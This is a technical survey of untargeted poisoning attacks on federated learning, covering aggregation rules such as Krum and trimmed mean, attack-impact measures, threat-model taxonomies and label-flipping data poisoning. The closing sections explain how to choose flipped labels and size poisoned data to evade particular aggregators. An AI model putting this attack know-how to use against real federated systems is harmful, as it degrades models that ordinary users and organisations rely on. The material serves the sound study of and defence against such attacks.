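# Untargeted poisoning attacks on federated learning, classified by what the attacker knows and can do

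## What is an untargeted poisoning attack on federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the current model to a group of participants called clients, which are usually phones or organisations. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results into the next version of the shared model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for rating the credit of small firms.

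The server has no access to the clients' data or training, so it can't fully verify the results they send. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls a few clients exploits this to corrupt the shared model, either by tampering with those clients' training data (data poisoning) or by directly sending false results (model poisoning). The attack is untargeted if the attacker aims to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general.

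### One training round

Suppose that $N$ clients belong to the system and that the shared model at round $t$ is a vector $\theta^t$ of $d$ parameters. In the notation below, which closely follows Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, the server first picks $n$ of the $N$ clients and sends them $\theta^t$. Client $k$ starts from $\theta^t$ and trains on its own dataset $D_k$ by stochastic gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce the error on a batch of examples. After $E$ passes over its data (epochs) it has a local model $\theta_k^t$, and it sends the server the difference:

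$$u_k^t = \theta_k^t - \theta^t$$

This vector is the client's update. The server puts the $n$ updates through an aggregation rule $F$, which turns them into a single vector, and moves the shared model accordingly:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \, F(u_1^t, \dots, u_n^t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets the step size. The next round starts from $\theta^{t+1}$ and, if $n$ is smaller than $N$, uses a new sample of clients.

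An attacker who controls client $k$ controls only $u_k^t$ in these formulas. The attacker can therefore harm the model in a given round only through $F$, which is why most defences replace $F$. The harm can also last beyond that round, because the honest clients start their next training from the displaced model. Their updates tend to pull the model back, so both the attack and the repair continue throughout training.

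The procedure just described, with several local epochs per round, is FedAvg. In FedSGD, an older and simpler variant, the client only draws a batch $b$ from its data, computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ (the measure of error) at the current model, $\partial \ell(b;\theta^t)/\partial \theta^t$, and sends it to the server. The gradient points in the direction that increases the error, so the server subtracts it, whereas it adds a FedAvg update. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, note that FedAvg converges faster and reaches higher accuracy. It also lets honest clients drift further apart between rounds, since each takes many steps on its own data before sending an update.

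### The clients and their data

Federated learning deployments are either cross-device or cross-silo. In cross-device deployments, the clients are a few thousand to billions of phones, watches and similar devices, and the server samples only a tiny share of them in each round ($n \ll N$). The devices have little computing power and unreliable connections, and some drop out midway. In cross-silo deployments, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round ($n = N$).

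In its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), describes cross-device speech models trained on smartphones and wearables, and a cross-silo brain-tumour model for which no single site held enough data. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) conducted interviews between May and September 2025 with 21 people who had experience of cross-silo projects. They report that cross-silo adoption is still limited, often for organisational and legal reasons, and that the most prominent systems in production are cross-device ones run by technology companies.

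Sampling greatly affects how often an attacker can take part in training. If 1% of a very large population of clients is compromised and the server draws 50 per round, about 60% of rounds will contain no compromised client ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$). In a cross-silo system, a compromised client is present in every round.

How the data are spread across clients matters as much. If every client's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), and honest updates differ only by chance. Real clients' data are rarely IID, since a phone holds what its owner typed and a hospital's patients reflect its region and specialities. When data are non-IID, honest updates point in different directions because the clients' data differ.

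The proofs for the best-known robust aggregation rules assume that honest clients' data is IID. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) requires honest clients to send independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every client's data comes from one distribution. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a widely used survey, warns that such guarantees may rest on assumptions that real learning problems often violate. When data is non-IID, a server that looks for unusual updates will also flag honest clients whose data differs from the rest.

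### Untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks

Untargeted attacks differ from other kinds of poisoning in their objective. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants errors on particular inputs or classes and usually prefers the model to work well elsewhere, to avoid suspicion. Backdoor attacks are targeted attacks in which some feature of the input triggers the error. The feature may occur naturally, such as a striped background behind a car, or it may be a mark that the attacker adds to the image. An untargeted attacker needs no special input and does not care which wrong answer the model gives. Shejwalkar and colleagues class untargeted poisoning as an attack on availability because it worsens the service for ordinary users with ordinary inputs.

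Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they do less damage, affecting only a subset of inputs. But a targeted attack may need fewer compromised clients, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, because the attacker pursues a narrower outcome. An untargeted attacker has to change the model's answers broadly while counteracting the updates from all the honest clients. Zhang and colleagues observe that model poisoning attacks are mainly untargeted and data poisoning attacks typically targeted. This is a tendency in published research, but an attacker who flips the labels on training examples can have either goal.

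An attack on all inputs at once would be obvious if accuracy collapsed, but a loss of a few points might not be. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters sorted by writer, on which federated training reaches about 85% accuracy without an attack and 78 to 82% under one. A provider that has only seen the attacked run doesn't know that 85% is possible, and will take 82% for the best the method can do. A rival company could profit from a gap of that size. This argument is strongest for a new application that the attacker poisons from the start. The loss would be much easier to spot if the provider had an earlier model on record, or a trustworthy test set with a known target accuracy.

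### "Byzantine" clients

Much of the literature on defences refers to Byzantine clients or workers. The term comes from distributed computing research in the early 1980s, where a Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave in any way, including sending misleading messages to the others. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and skewed local data as possible causes of such faults. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), adds software bugs, slow networks and attackers trying to compromise the whole system. Sabotage is therefore one of several possible causes, and the server cannot tell from an update which one produced it.

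The term "Byzantine" implies a very powerful attacker, because a proof that covers every possible fault has to hold in the worst case. Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine workers cooperate and give them full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that all other workers propose. Yin and colleagues also allow complete knowledge and collusion. This assumption is sensible for a guarantee, since a rule that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones, but it is extreme as a description of an actual attacker.

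### The aggregation rules

The rules below appear in nearly every experiment on untargeted attacks. Let $m$ be the number of compromised clients among the $n$ in a round; we omit the index $t$. The server does not observe $m$, so the operator has to assume a value for any rule that needs it.

The plain average is the standard choice, and it involves no check of any kind:

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k$$

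A single client that may send any vector it likes can move this average anywhere.

Norm bounding limits the length of each update. The server fixes a threshold $\tau$, shrinks any longer update to length $\tau$ without changing its direction, and averages:

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_k\rVert_2}\right)$$

It discards nothing, so a false update of acceptable length counts in full.

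Yin and colleagues analyse two rules that treat each of the $d$ coordinates separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle one of the $n$ values in coordinate $j$:

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n)_j = \mathrm{med}\{u_{1,j},\dots,u_{n,j}\}$$

For the trimmed mean it removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values, with $\beta$ below one half, and averages the set $U_j$ of those that remain:

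$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n)_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

Both rules rank the values in each coordinate and treat the largest and smallest as suspect. In experiments, $\beta$ is often set so that the server removes exactly $m$ values at each end.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, works on whole updates and checks how close each one lies to others. An obvious way to do this would be to choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the rest. Two colluding clients can defeat that. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other places its own vector at that centre and wins. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count only near neighbours. For each update the server adds up the squared distances to the $n-m-2$ updates closest to it,

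$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-m-2} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert_2^2$$

and the update with the lowest score becomes the aggregate. The others play no further part. The guarantee requires $2m + 2 < n$, so compromised clients must be a minority, and it also requires that honest gradients scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient.

Throwing away all but one update is wasteful, and Multi-Krum is the remedy. The server picks one update by Krum, sets it aside, repeats the procedure on the remainder until it has $c$ updates (with $n - c > 2m + 2$), and averages them:

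$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i \in S} u_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen updates. A cheaper version computes the scores once and takes the $c$ lowest. Papers use the name for both, and the theory took years to catch up with the practice. The 2017 paper sketches a proof for the repeated version and leaves the cheaper one open. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains a proof for a slightly altered rule of the cheaper kind. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum itself is robust, and remark that practitioners often preferred it to Krum all along because it performed better.

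The table shows each rule's output for a single coordinate in a small example with seven clients, using $m = 1$, $\tau = 2$ and $c = 2$. Six clients are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, with a mean of 1.2. The seventh is compromised and sends −10. The last column is unrelated to the example. It comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues and gives the accuracy of a model trained under each rule with no attack, on non-IID data from CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) spread over 1,000 clients.

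| Rule | Property checked | Output in the example | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | −0.40 | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | length of the update | 0.74 | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | rank in each coordinate | 1.00 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | rank in each coordinate | 1.08 | 86.6% |
| Krum | distance to nearest updates | 1.00 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | distance to nearest updates | 1.10 | 86.2% |

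Under the average, one client out of seven reverses the direction of the step. The other rules keep the correct sign, but −10 is a conspicuous value. If the compromised client had sent 0.8, which an honest client also sent, the median and the trimmed mean would still have been 1.00 and 1.08, and nothing about the update would have looked odd. Without the compromised client, they would have been 1.10 and 1.15, so −10 and 0.8 cause the same small shift.

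Some influence of this sort is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a well-behaved class of learning problems (strongly convex ones), no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sN}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the compromised fraction, $s$ the number of examples per client, and all $N$ clients take part. More clients shrink the second term. They do nothing about the first, which is the attacker's share. The trimmed mean attains this rate, and the median does so when each client has enough data. All of this holds for IID data.

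The last column of the table shows how much robust aggregation can reduce performance when nobody attacks. Krum loses about 40 points, presumably because one client's update contains little information about the other clients' data. Multi-Krum recovers nearly all of that loss by averaging several updates. The computation for the average and for norm bounding grows in proportion to $n$, while for Krum and Multi-Krum it grows with $n^2$ because they compare every pair of updates.

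Three more rules come up later. Bulyan repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to select updates, then takes a trimmed average of the selected updates in each coordinate. According to the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), this reduces a compromised client's leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. DnC (divide-and-conquer) is a spectral filter. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops those furthest out along it. With FLTrust, the server computes its own update on a small clean dataset and weights each client by how closely the client's update agrees with it.

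### Attack impact

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as

$$I = A - A^*$$

where $A$ is the highest accuracy that the shared model reaches in any round of training without an attack, and $A^*$ is the highest it reaches under the attack. The unit is percentage points. In the FEMNIST case above, a fall from 85% to between 78 and 82% is an impact of 3 to 7 points.

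Both terms in the definition are maxima over the whole of training, so an attack that wrecks the model after its accuracy has peaked registers as no impact. The baseline $A$ also depends on the aggregation rule. In the CIFAR10 setting above, a model trained with Krum reaches 46.9% accuracy without an attack. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so an attack that reduced this model to guessing would have an impact of about 37 points, compared with roughly 77 under the average. Because a low attack impact can reflect a model that was poor to begin with, it should be reported with the accuracy without an attack.

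## How are attackers classified by what they know and what they can do?

Attack impact depends on the attacker as well as on the aggregation rule. A loss of 40 points should be interpreted differently if the attacker read every honest update before sending a false one than if the attacker only relabelled photographs on a few phones. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

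These three headings are older than federated learning. Barreno and colleagues' *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) sorted attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished model, by the kind of harm, and by how specific the target is. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018) organised the field by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), by Fang, Cao and colleagues, adapted a scheme by Suciu and colleagues that treats knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples separately. It dropped the features, since anyone who controls a client already knows them, and treated the server's aggregation rule as the algorithm and the honest clients' data as the training examples.

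For untargeted attacks the goal is fixed, so attackers differ only in knowledge and capability.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the shared model can range from nothing (no-box) to all the parameters and outputs (white-box). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* adds two cases in between. A black-box attacker cannot read the parameters but may see the model's outputs for some inputs. An attacker with stale white-box access has an old copy of the model, for instance from a client that took part in an earlier round. Black-box access gets less attention in federated learning than in other areas of machine learning because the server sends the whole model to the clients.

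In a cross-device system, an attacker has white-box access only in rounds when the server samples at least one of its clients. If the server draws 50 clients per round from a very large population, an attacker that controls 0.01% of the clients sees the current model in only about 0.5% of rounds. It would need to control about 1.4% of the clients to see the model in half of the rounds.

An attacker may know the honest clients' data or their updates. Data is more useful, because an attacker who also has the shared model and the training settings can use a client's data to compute roughly what that client will send, in this round and in later ones. An update shows only one client's contribution to one round, and to exploit it in that round, the attacker must obtain it before the compromised clients report.

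Attackers without either can estimate. They let the compromised clients train honestly on their own clean data and average the results:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in C} \tilde{u}_k$$

Here $C$ is the set of $m$ compromised clients in the round and $\tilde{u}_k$ is the update that client $k$ would have sent without the attack. Suppose that the data are IID and that honest updates vary in some coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate then typically misses the true average of the $n-m$ honest updates by

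$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n-m}}$$

The error in the attacker's estimate is $0.35\sigma$ with 10 compromised clients out of 50, and $1.01\sigma$ with only one. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how many clients are compromised and whether they pool their data. Non-IID data can make the estimate worse, because the compromised clients' data may differ systematically from everyone else's.

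The shared model is another source of information about honest clients. An attacker who receives it in two consecutive rounds can subtract one version from the other and obtain the combined effect of all updates. If the server uses the plain average and the attacker knows $n$ and $\eta$, the honest clients' exact average for the past round follows:

$$\frac{1}{n-m}\left(\frac{n}{\eta}\left(\theta^{t+1}-\theta^{t}\right) - \sum_{k \in C} u_k^t\right)$$

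In a cross-silo system, a compromised client receives every version of the model, so the attacker can do this calculation in every round. The usual division into full and partial knowledge does not account for it.

The attacker may also know the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues note that a provider might publish it to make the system more transparent and trusted. Shejwalkar points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), that a provider may equally well conceal the rule or its parameters. If only the parameters are concealed, an attacker can know that the server uses norm bounding without knowing the threshold $\tau$.

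An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can assume one, as Fang and colleagues do, and hope that the false updates also work against the real one. The attacker can also partly make up for not knowing the rule by repeatedly observing the shared model. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a "blind" version of their targeted attack, which adjusts the false models according to the aggregated model that the unknown rule produces.

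### What the attacker can do

The most important distinction in capability is whether the attacker controls the training software or its output, which model poisoning requires and data poisoning does not. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because every data poisoning attack results in a false update that an attacker able to send arbitrary vectors could send directly.

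The reverse does not hold in general. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of $\max(x,y)$, whose derivative with respect to either variable is always 0 or 1. No training data can produce a derivative of 5, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter 5. It is less clear how much this matters for a whole neural network. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger but gives no formal result.

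Model poisoning attackers also differ in how much access they have. Zhang and colleagues distinguish those who change the training configuration (the learning rate, the number of epochs or the loss function), those who alter the finished update using only their own information, and those who construct it from other clients' updates. The format of the updates may also limit what an attacker can send. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) concerns systems in which clients randomise their reports to protect privacy. In these systems, the attacker can submit any value that fits the protocol's format.

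Researchers assume very different fractions of compromised clients. Fang and colleagues allow anything below 50%, because a majority could easily manipulate the model. Shejwalkar uses 20% by default. In a cross-device system, the fraction also varies between rounds because the server samples clients at random. Suppose 20% of a large population is compromised and the server draws 10 clients. Krum's guarantee covers at most three compromised clients, but about 12% of rounds include four or more. An experiment that puts exactly two compromised clients in every round would never exceed Krum's limit.

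An attacker can raise the fraction of clients it controls by creating fake clients or by taking over real ones. Fang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but fake clients give the attacker less knowledge, because they have no real users and so no honest data to use for estimates.

Attacks are usually classified by timing as offline or online. Shejwalkar and colleagues define an offline attacker as one who poisons the clients once, before training, and an online attacker as one who does so "repeatedly and adaptively". An attack can be repeated without being adaptive, as when a client always reverses the sign of its update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* separates participation (how often the attacker can intervene) from adaptability (whether the attacker can change the attack's settings during the attack). When there are hundreds of millions of devices, a client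 may take part only once, in which case being able to adapt doesn't help it.

Collusion can change that, because compromised clients may pass information to clients that the server selects later, as well as coordinate within a round. A series of one-time participants can then behave like one attacker who is present for much longer.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, give a formal definition of attackers who do not collude. Let $P_i$ be what compromised client $i$ knew before the round and $K_i$ everything it knows when it constructs its update. The clients are non-collusive if, for every pair $i \neq j$,

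$$(K_i \setminus P_i) \cap (K_j \setminus P_j) = \emptyset$$

Taken literally, the condition fails whenever the server selects two compromised clients in the same round, because both receive the new shared model. It only makes sense for private information, which is how Mouri and colleagues describe it in words. The condition also allows attackers to plan in advance. For example, malware can carry the same objective and instructions to every phone it infects, and the copies will then act alike without exchanging messages.

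### Eight combinations, of which two are kept

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attacks by whether they poison data or the model, whether the attacker has no-box or white-box access to the shared model, and whether the attack is offline or online. They consider two of the eight combinations relevant to production systems. The labels T4 and T5 are swapped between their text and their table, so naming each combination in words is safer.

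| What the attacker changes | Shared model | Timing | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No-box | Offline | Discarded | Model poisoning brings white-box access by default |
| Updates | No-box | Online | Discarded | Model poisoning brings white-box access by default |
| Updates | White-box | Offline | Discarded | The attacker could mount a stronger online attack |
| Updates | White-box | Online | Kept | Powerful, though limited to very few clients |
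| Data | No-box | Offline | Kept | Requires no access to the inside of the device |
| Data | No-box | Online | Discarded | The attacker cannot adapt data to an unseen model |
| Data | White-box | Offline | Discarded | White-box access would permit online model poisoning |
| Data | White-box | Online | Discarded | White-box access would permit online model poisoning |

Model poisoning does imply white-box access when the attacker controls a client, because the client's software must receive the model before it can produce an update. A possible but narrow exception is an attacker who alters updates in transit between client and server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions this route, and such an attacker would be no-box if they could change the upload but not read the download. More commonly, the attacker has access to the model but the attack doesn't use it. In the Gaussian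 attack, for example, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, compromised clients just send random noise. The two no-box combinations therefore contain attacks only if the grid classifies them by the knowledge they use rather than the knowledge the attacker has.

Offline model poisoning with white-box access is possible, but it is excluded because an attacker with that much control would do better to attack online. This argument is persuasive as long as "online" includes malware that someone installs once and never contacts again. Such malware can compute a new false update from each model it receives, so it counts as online under the definition above, even though the attacker acted only once.

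The case against white-box data poisoning is weaker. It rests partly on the number of devices an attacker would need to see the model in most rounds. But the model poisoning attacker, whom Shejwalkar and colleagues still include and limit to about 0.01% of clients, faces the same difficulty. The difficulty hardly hinders either attacker, because a client can act only when it is selected, and a selected client always receives the current model.

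The rest of the argument is that anyone who can read the model can also falsify updates. This is plausible on a phone whose operating system the attacker has broken into. It would not be true if the phone's hardware could prove that it had computed the update correctly, a defence that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests for future work. If the proof covered the computation but not the data, an attacker who could read the model could only poison the data. A hospital employee might be in the same position, with permission to view the model and edit records but no way to change the training software. Some attackers can see a model without compromising anything, because training may start from a public one.

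Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out the remaining combination, data poisoning that is both no-box and online, because an attacker who can't see the current model can't generate new poisoned data in response to it. They also rule out learning from queries, because the model that answers the user on a phone is separate from the one in training. But the deployed model normally comes from earlier training, so an attacker could wait for a new release, test how well it works and change the poisoned data accordingly. This feedback would be slow and out of date, and would probably help little in a short training run.

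The two remaining combinations are a sensible starting point for cross-device systems, but they rest on assumptions that the grid does not show. Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out full knowledge of honest data from the start as impractical, and they let compromised clients share data and updates. In both combinations, the attacker also knows the aggregation rule. Adding honest data, collusion and the aggregation rule as two-way axes would give 64 combinations instead of eight. The definition of "no-box" also excludes knowledge of the model's architecture, yet Shejwalkar and colleagues test their data poisoning attacker both with and without that knowledge.

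### Other published taxonomies

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* divides model inspection, collusion, participation and adaptability more finely than the grid does. It has no axis for the honest clients' updates or the aggregation rule, and it presents its list as incomplete.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used those two missing axes in an earlier paper, *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), which Shejwalkar restates in his dissertation. Combining the axes gives four attackers: one who knows both the honest updates and the aggregation rule, one who knows only the rule, one who knows only the updates, and one who knows neither. All four can read the shared model, write their own updates and control up to half of the clients. The attacker who knows neither is the weakest of the four. Shejwalkar calls it the "weakest possible adversary" in federated learning, but an attacker who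 can only change data is weaker, as is one whose compromised clients cannot communicate.

Fang and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule and has to guess it, so Shejwalkar's statement that their attacks assume complete knowledge of the rule is too strict. The attacks do have to be designed against some rule, so an attacker who guesses wrong has to rely on the false updates also working against the rule actually in use.

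Zhang and colleagues record five kinds of knowledge for each attack: the training dataset, the training process, the benign updates, the malicious updates and the defence strategy. Collusion gives an attacker knowledge of other compromised clients' updates, so they have moved collusion from capability to knowledge. They call an attack "omniscient" if it relies on information from any other client, including compromised ones, so an attack can be omniscient in their sense without any access to an honest client. Blanchard and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the system.

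Some surveys mix the axes. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) divides poisoning into data and model poisoning, then lists collusion as a kind of data poisoning, although colluding clients can also falsify updates. The same list includes an attack in which the attacker uses a generative network to imitate other participants' examples and then uses the imitations to craft scaled updates, which involves access to both data and updates.

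The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks across all of machine learning by learning method, stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides by NIST's Apostol Vassilev list federated learning as one of several learning methods and name four capabilities: control over the training set, control of the model, control of the source code, and query access. Control of the training set corresponds to data poisoning, and sending false updates is a form of model control. Knowledge has a single scale, from black-box through grey-box to white-box, which works when one organisation owns both the data and the model. In federated learning, an attacker may know every parameter of the shared model but nothing about the honest updates or the defence. The term "grey-box" covers both this attacker and one who knows the defence but not the model.

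### The meanings of "full knowledge"

Many papers avoid this problem by stating that the attacker has full or partial knowledge, but they don't agree on what that knowledge covers.

| Source | Term | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Full knowledge | Every client's data and local model; the rule is a separate question |
| Wei and colleagues | Full knowledge | Every client's data and local model, and the rule |
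| Wei and colleagues | No knowledge | The compromised clients' data and local models, but not the rule |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Full knowledge | Every client's data |
| Shejwalkar, on attack design | Full knowledge | The honest clients' updates and the rule |
| Mouri and colleagues | Full knowledge | Every client's code and data |
| *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* | Global knowledge | The number of honest clients and their randomised reports |
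| *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* | Partial knowledge | The number of honest clients, but not their reports |

Shejwalkar's dissertation uses "full knowledge" in two of these senses. Its chapter on threat models defines the term by data, as the joint paper does, while its chapter on attacks applies it to an attacker who knows the updates and the rule. An attacker with "no knowledge" in Wei and colleagues' scheme would have partial knowledge in Fang and colleagues' scheme. Definitions also change when later papers summarise them. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes Fang and colleagues' full knowledge as access to all honest updates and leaves out the data.

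Two attacks may both assume "full knowledge" even though only one is designed against the server's actual aggregation rule. If that attack does more damage, the reason could be a better method or simply more information. A clear threat model should specify separately whether the attacker knows the honest data, the honest updates and the aggregation rule.

The name of an attack also does not determine what the attacker knows. Many attacks start from the average honest update, and their formulas can use either the true average or the estimate $\hat{\mu}$. Fang and colleagues ran their attacks both ways, as did Shejwalkar. Knowing the honest updates can change an attack's impact tenfold or hardly at all. In one of Shejwalkar's experiments, on FEMNIST with 20% of clients compromised, his attack tailored to Krum has an impact of 30.0 points when the attacker knows the honest updates and 2.9 when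 the attacker has to estimate them. For his attack on the trimmed mean on CIFAR10, the impacts are 45.8 and 45.0.

### Four levels of attack

Attacks are easier to compare when grouped by the access they need and the information they use, regardless of what else the attacker might have. Sending random noise, for example, belongs with attacks that don't use honest updates, even if the attacker could read them all.

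| Level | What the attacker changes | Shared model | Honest updates | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | Training data of compromised clients | Usually no-box | Not used directly | Known or unknown |
| False updates without sight of honest ones | Updates | White-box, though some attacks ignore it | Not used | Not used |
| Honest updates seen or estimated | Updates | White-box | Seen, or estimated from compromised clients' clean data | Not used |
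| Defence known | Updates | White-box | Usually seen or estimated | Known |

The levels form a partial order, so some pairs of attackers cannot be ranked. One attacker is at least as strong as another only if it can do everything the other can and knows everything the other knows. An attacker who sees the honest updates but does not know the aggregation rule therefore cannot be ranked against one who knows the rule but has to estimate the updates. The data poisoning attacker that Shejwalkar and colleagues keep also cannot be ranked against many model poisoning attackers, because it knows the aggregation rule and they do not, but only they can write an update directly.

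The fraction of clients an attacker can compromise complicates the order further. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, because model poisoning requires breaking into each device. An attacker who can only poison data may therefore control ten times as many clients, and only an experiment can show whether the extra clients outweigh the weaker access.

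## How much harm can an attacker do by changing only training data?

A data poisoning attacker can influence an update only through the training examples the client's software uses to compute it. The easiest way is to leave the inputs unchanged and give them wrong labels.

### Flipping labels

In static label flipping, which Fang and colleagues applied to federated learning, the attacker replaces every label $y$ with $C-1-y$, where the $C$ classes are numbered from 0 to $C-1$. With ten classes, 0 swaps with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. The attacker does this once, before training, and needs no information about the model. When $C$ is odd, this mapping leaves the middle class unchanged. For odd $C$, Shejwalkar and colleagues give the mapping as $C-y$, but this sends class 0 to a class that doesn't exist, so an implementation has to handle class 0 separately. Tolpegin and colleagues' *Data Poisoning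 Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) used the same access for a targeted attack, which relabels only chosen classes.

The effect on the update is easiest to see in softmax regression, a simple classifier with one weight vector $\theta_k$ per class. For an input $x$ it computes a score $\theta_k \cdot x$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, write out the gradient for an example labelled $y$:

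$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = -x\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_k\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the rest. Summing over the classes gives the squared length of the whole gradient:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2\Big(1 - 2p_y + \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

Suppose a fairly well-trained model sees an image of a 3. It gives "3" a probability of 0.90 and "6" a probability of 0.01, and divides the remaining 0.09 equally among the other eight digits. With the correct label, the gradient has length $0.11\lVert x\rVert$. With the label flipped to 6, it has length $1.34\lVert x\rVert$, nearly 13 times as much, and the resulting step lowers the score of the right answer. The gap widens as the model improves, because the gradients from correctly labelled examples shrink.

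The formula also shows that the gradient is longest when $p_y$ is smallest, so the wrong label with the largest effect is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Dynamic label flipping, which Shejwalkar and colleagues introduced alongside their tests of the static version, uses this label. A no-box attacker can't query the shared model, so the attacker trains a substitute, or surrogate, on the compromised clients' clean data, runs each example through it, and relabels the example with the class that has the lowest probability.

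The surrogate works best if it resembles the real model. In an experiment on FEMNIST, the shared model was LeNet, an early convolutional network for recognising digits. Dynamic flipping did less damage when the attacker's surrogate used a different convolutional design than when it was also a LeNet. Static flipping does not have this weakness, but which of the two is stronger depends on the dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried both and, where appropriate, reported the more damaging result. This slightly favours the attacker, since a real one would have to choose in advance.

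### How much data to flip

Shejwalkar and colleagues state the attacker's problem as a search for the poisoned dataset $D_p$ that moves the aggregate as far as possible from the honest average $\bar{u}$:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \big\lVert \bar{u} - F(u',\dots,u',u_1,u_2,\dots)\big\rVert, \qquad u' = \mathrm{Train}(D_p,\theta)-\theta$$

Here $u'$ is the update that training on $D_p$ produces. All $m$ compromised clients send $u'$, and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the honest updates available to the attacker. This optimisation problem is hard to solve directly. Fang and colleagues found that one optimisation method took about ten days to compute poison for part of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and that the poison was ineffective. A no-box attacker also doesn't know $\theta$. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore keep the flipped labels and adjust only the number of flipped examples on each compromised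 client.

The number of examples matters because a client makes a fixed number of passes over its data in small batches, so more data means more training steps. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' FEMNIST experiments, clients made five passes with batches of ten. With those settings, a client with 20 examples takes 10 steps before sending its update, and a client with 20,000 takes 10,000. If the labels are wrong, each step tends to move the local model further in a harmful direction. Shejwalkar and colleagues confirmed on FEMNIST that the length of the update and the resulting model's loss rise steadily with the amount of flipped data.

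A longer update helps the attacker against some aggregation rules and exposes the client under others, so they fit the amount to the rule.

| Rule | Flipped data per compromised client | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Very large | A longer update moves the average further |
| Norm bounding | Very large | The server shortens the update but keeps its harmful direction |
| Trimmed mean | Very large | The aggregate's deviation grew with the amount in tests |
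| Multi-Krum | Close to an honest client's amount | A long update lies far from the honest ones, so the server drops it |

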